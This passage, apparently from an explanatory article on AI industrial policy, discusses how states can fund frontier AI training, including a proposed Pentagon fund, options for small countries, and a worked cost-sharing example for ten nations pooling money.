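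A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned fund that makes such investments and can reinvest the profits. The Pentagon wants $1 billion to start a national security fund that could invest in AI hardware, among other things. The Pentagon plans to ask for no more after that, and to expand the fund by raising money from government assets and reinvesting returns. At 0.003% of GDP, the fund would be far too small to pay for a leading AI project for many years. Abu Dhabi's state-backed investor MGX already owns shares in OpenAI and xAI.

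### What can smaller states do?

Small states can host data centres, buy shares in foreign AI companies or specialise in something the leading projects need. A host country collects taxes and gains some bargaining power, but it doesn't control the models. Shares provide income but usually little say in what the company does. South Korea and the Netherlands are in a stronger position because AI developers depend on Korean memory and Dutch chipmaking machines.

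Several countries could also pay for one project together. Suppose ten countries, each with a GDP of $2 trillion, spend 0.2% of GDP a year on a joint project from 2027 to 2029. Each pays $4 billion a year, and the project has $120 billion in total. Using Berg and Ho's formula, with two more years of improvement in chips before the project starts, the results are:

| | Spending per year | Largest run at the end of 2029 | Delay behind a 3×10^29 FLOP run |
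|---|---|---|---|
| One country alone | $4 billion | 3.3×10^27 FLOP | 3.3 years |
| Ten countries together | $40 billion | 3.3×10^28 FLOP | 1.6 years |

The comparison assumes that the largest run reaches 3×10^29 FLOP by then and that computation grows fourfold a year. Under these assumptions, the ten countries would halve their delay by combining their money, but they would still be behind. They could catch up by each spending nine times as much, or 1.8% of GDP a year, if they could find the chips and power.

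The partners would also have to agree on where to build the data centres and who could use the model. The physics laboratory CERN shares its costs according to members' national income, but its budget is less than a twentieth of $40 billion a year. The European Space Agency gives each country's industry contracts roughly in proportion to what that country pays. This helps keep members' support, but it can stop the agency from choosing the cheapest supplier. Dividing an AI project's chips among ten countries to satisfy everyone would make it harder to train one large model.

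Joining a larger country's programme is cheaper. Japan will provide $500 million of a $1 billion budget for the Genesis Mission, according to CoinGeek's *US taps Japan for $1B AI supremacy mission*. That is about 0.01% of Japan's GDP. In return, Japan gets access to American data and technology, but only for as long as the United States continues to share them.
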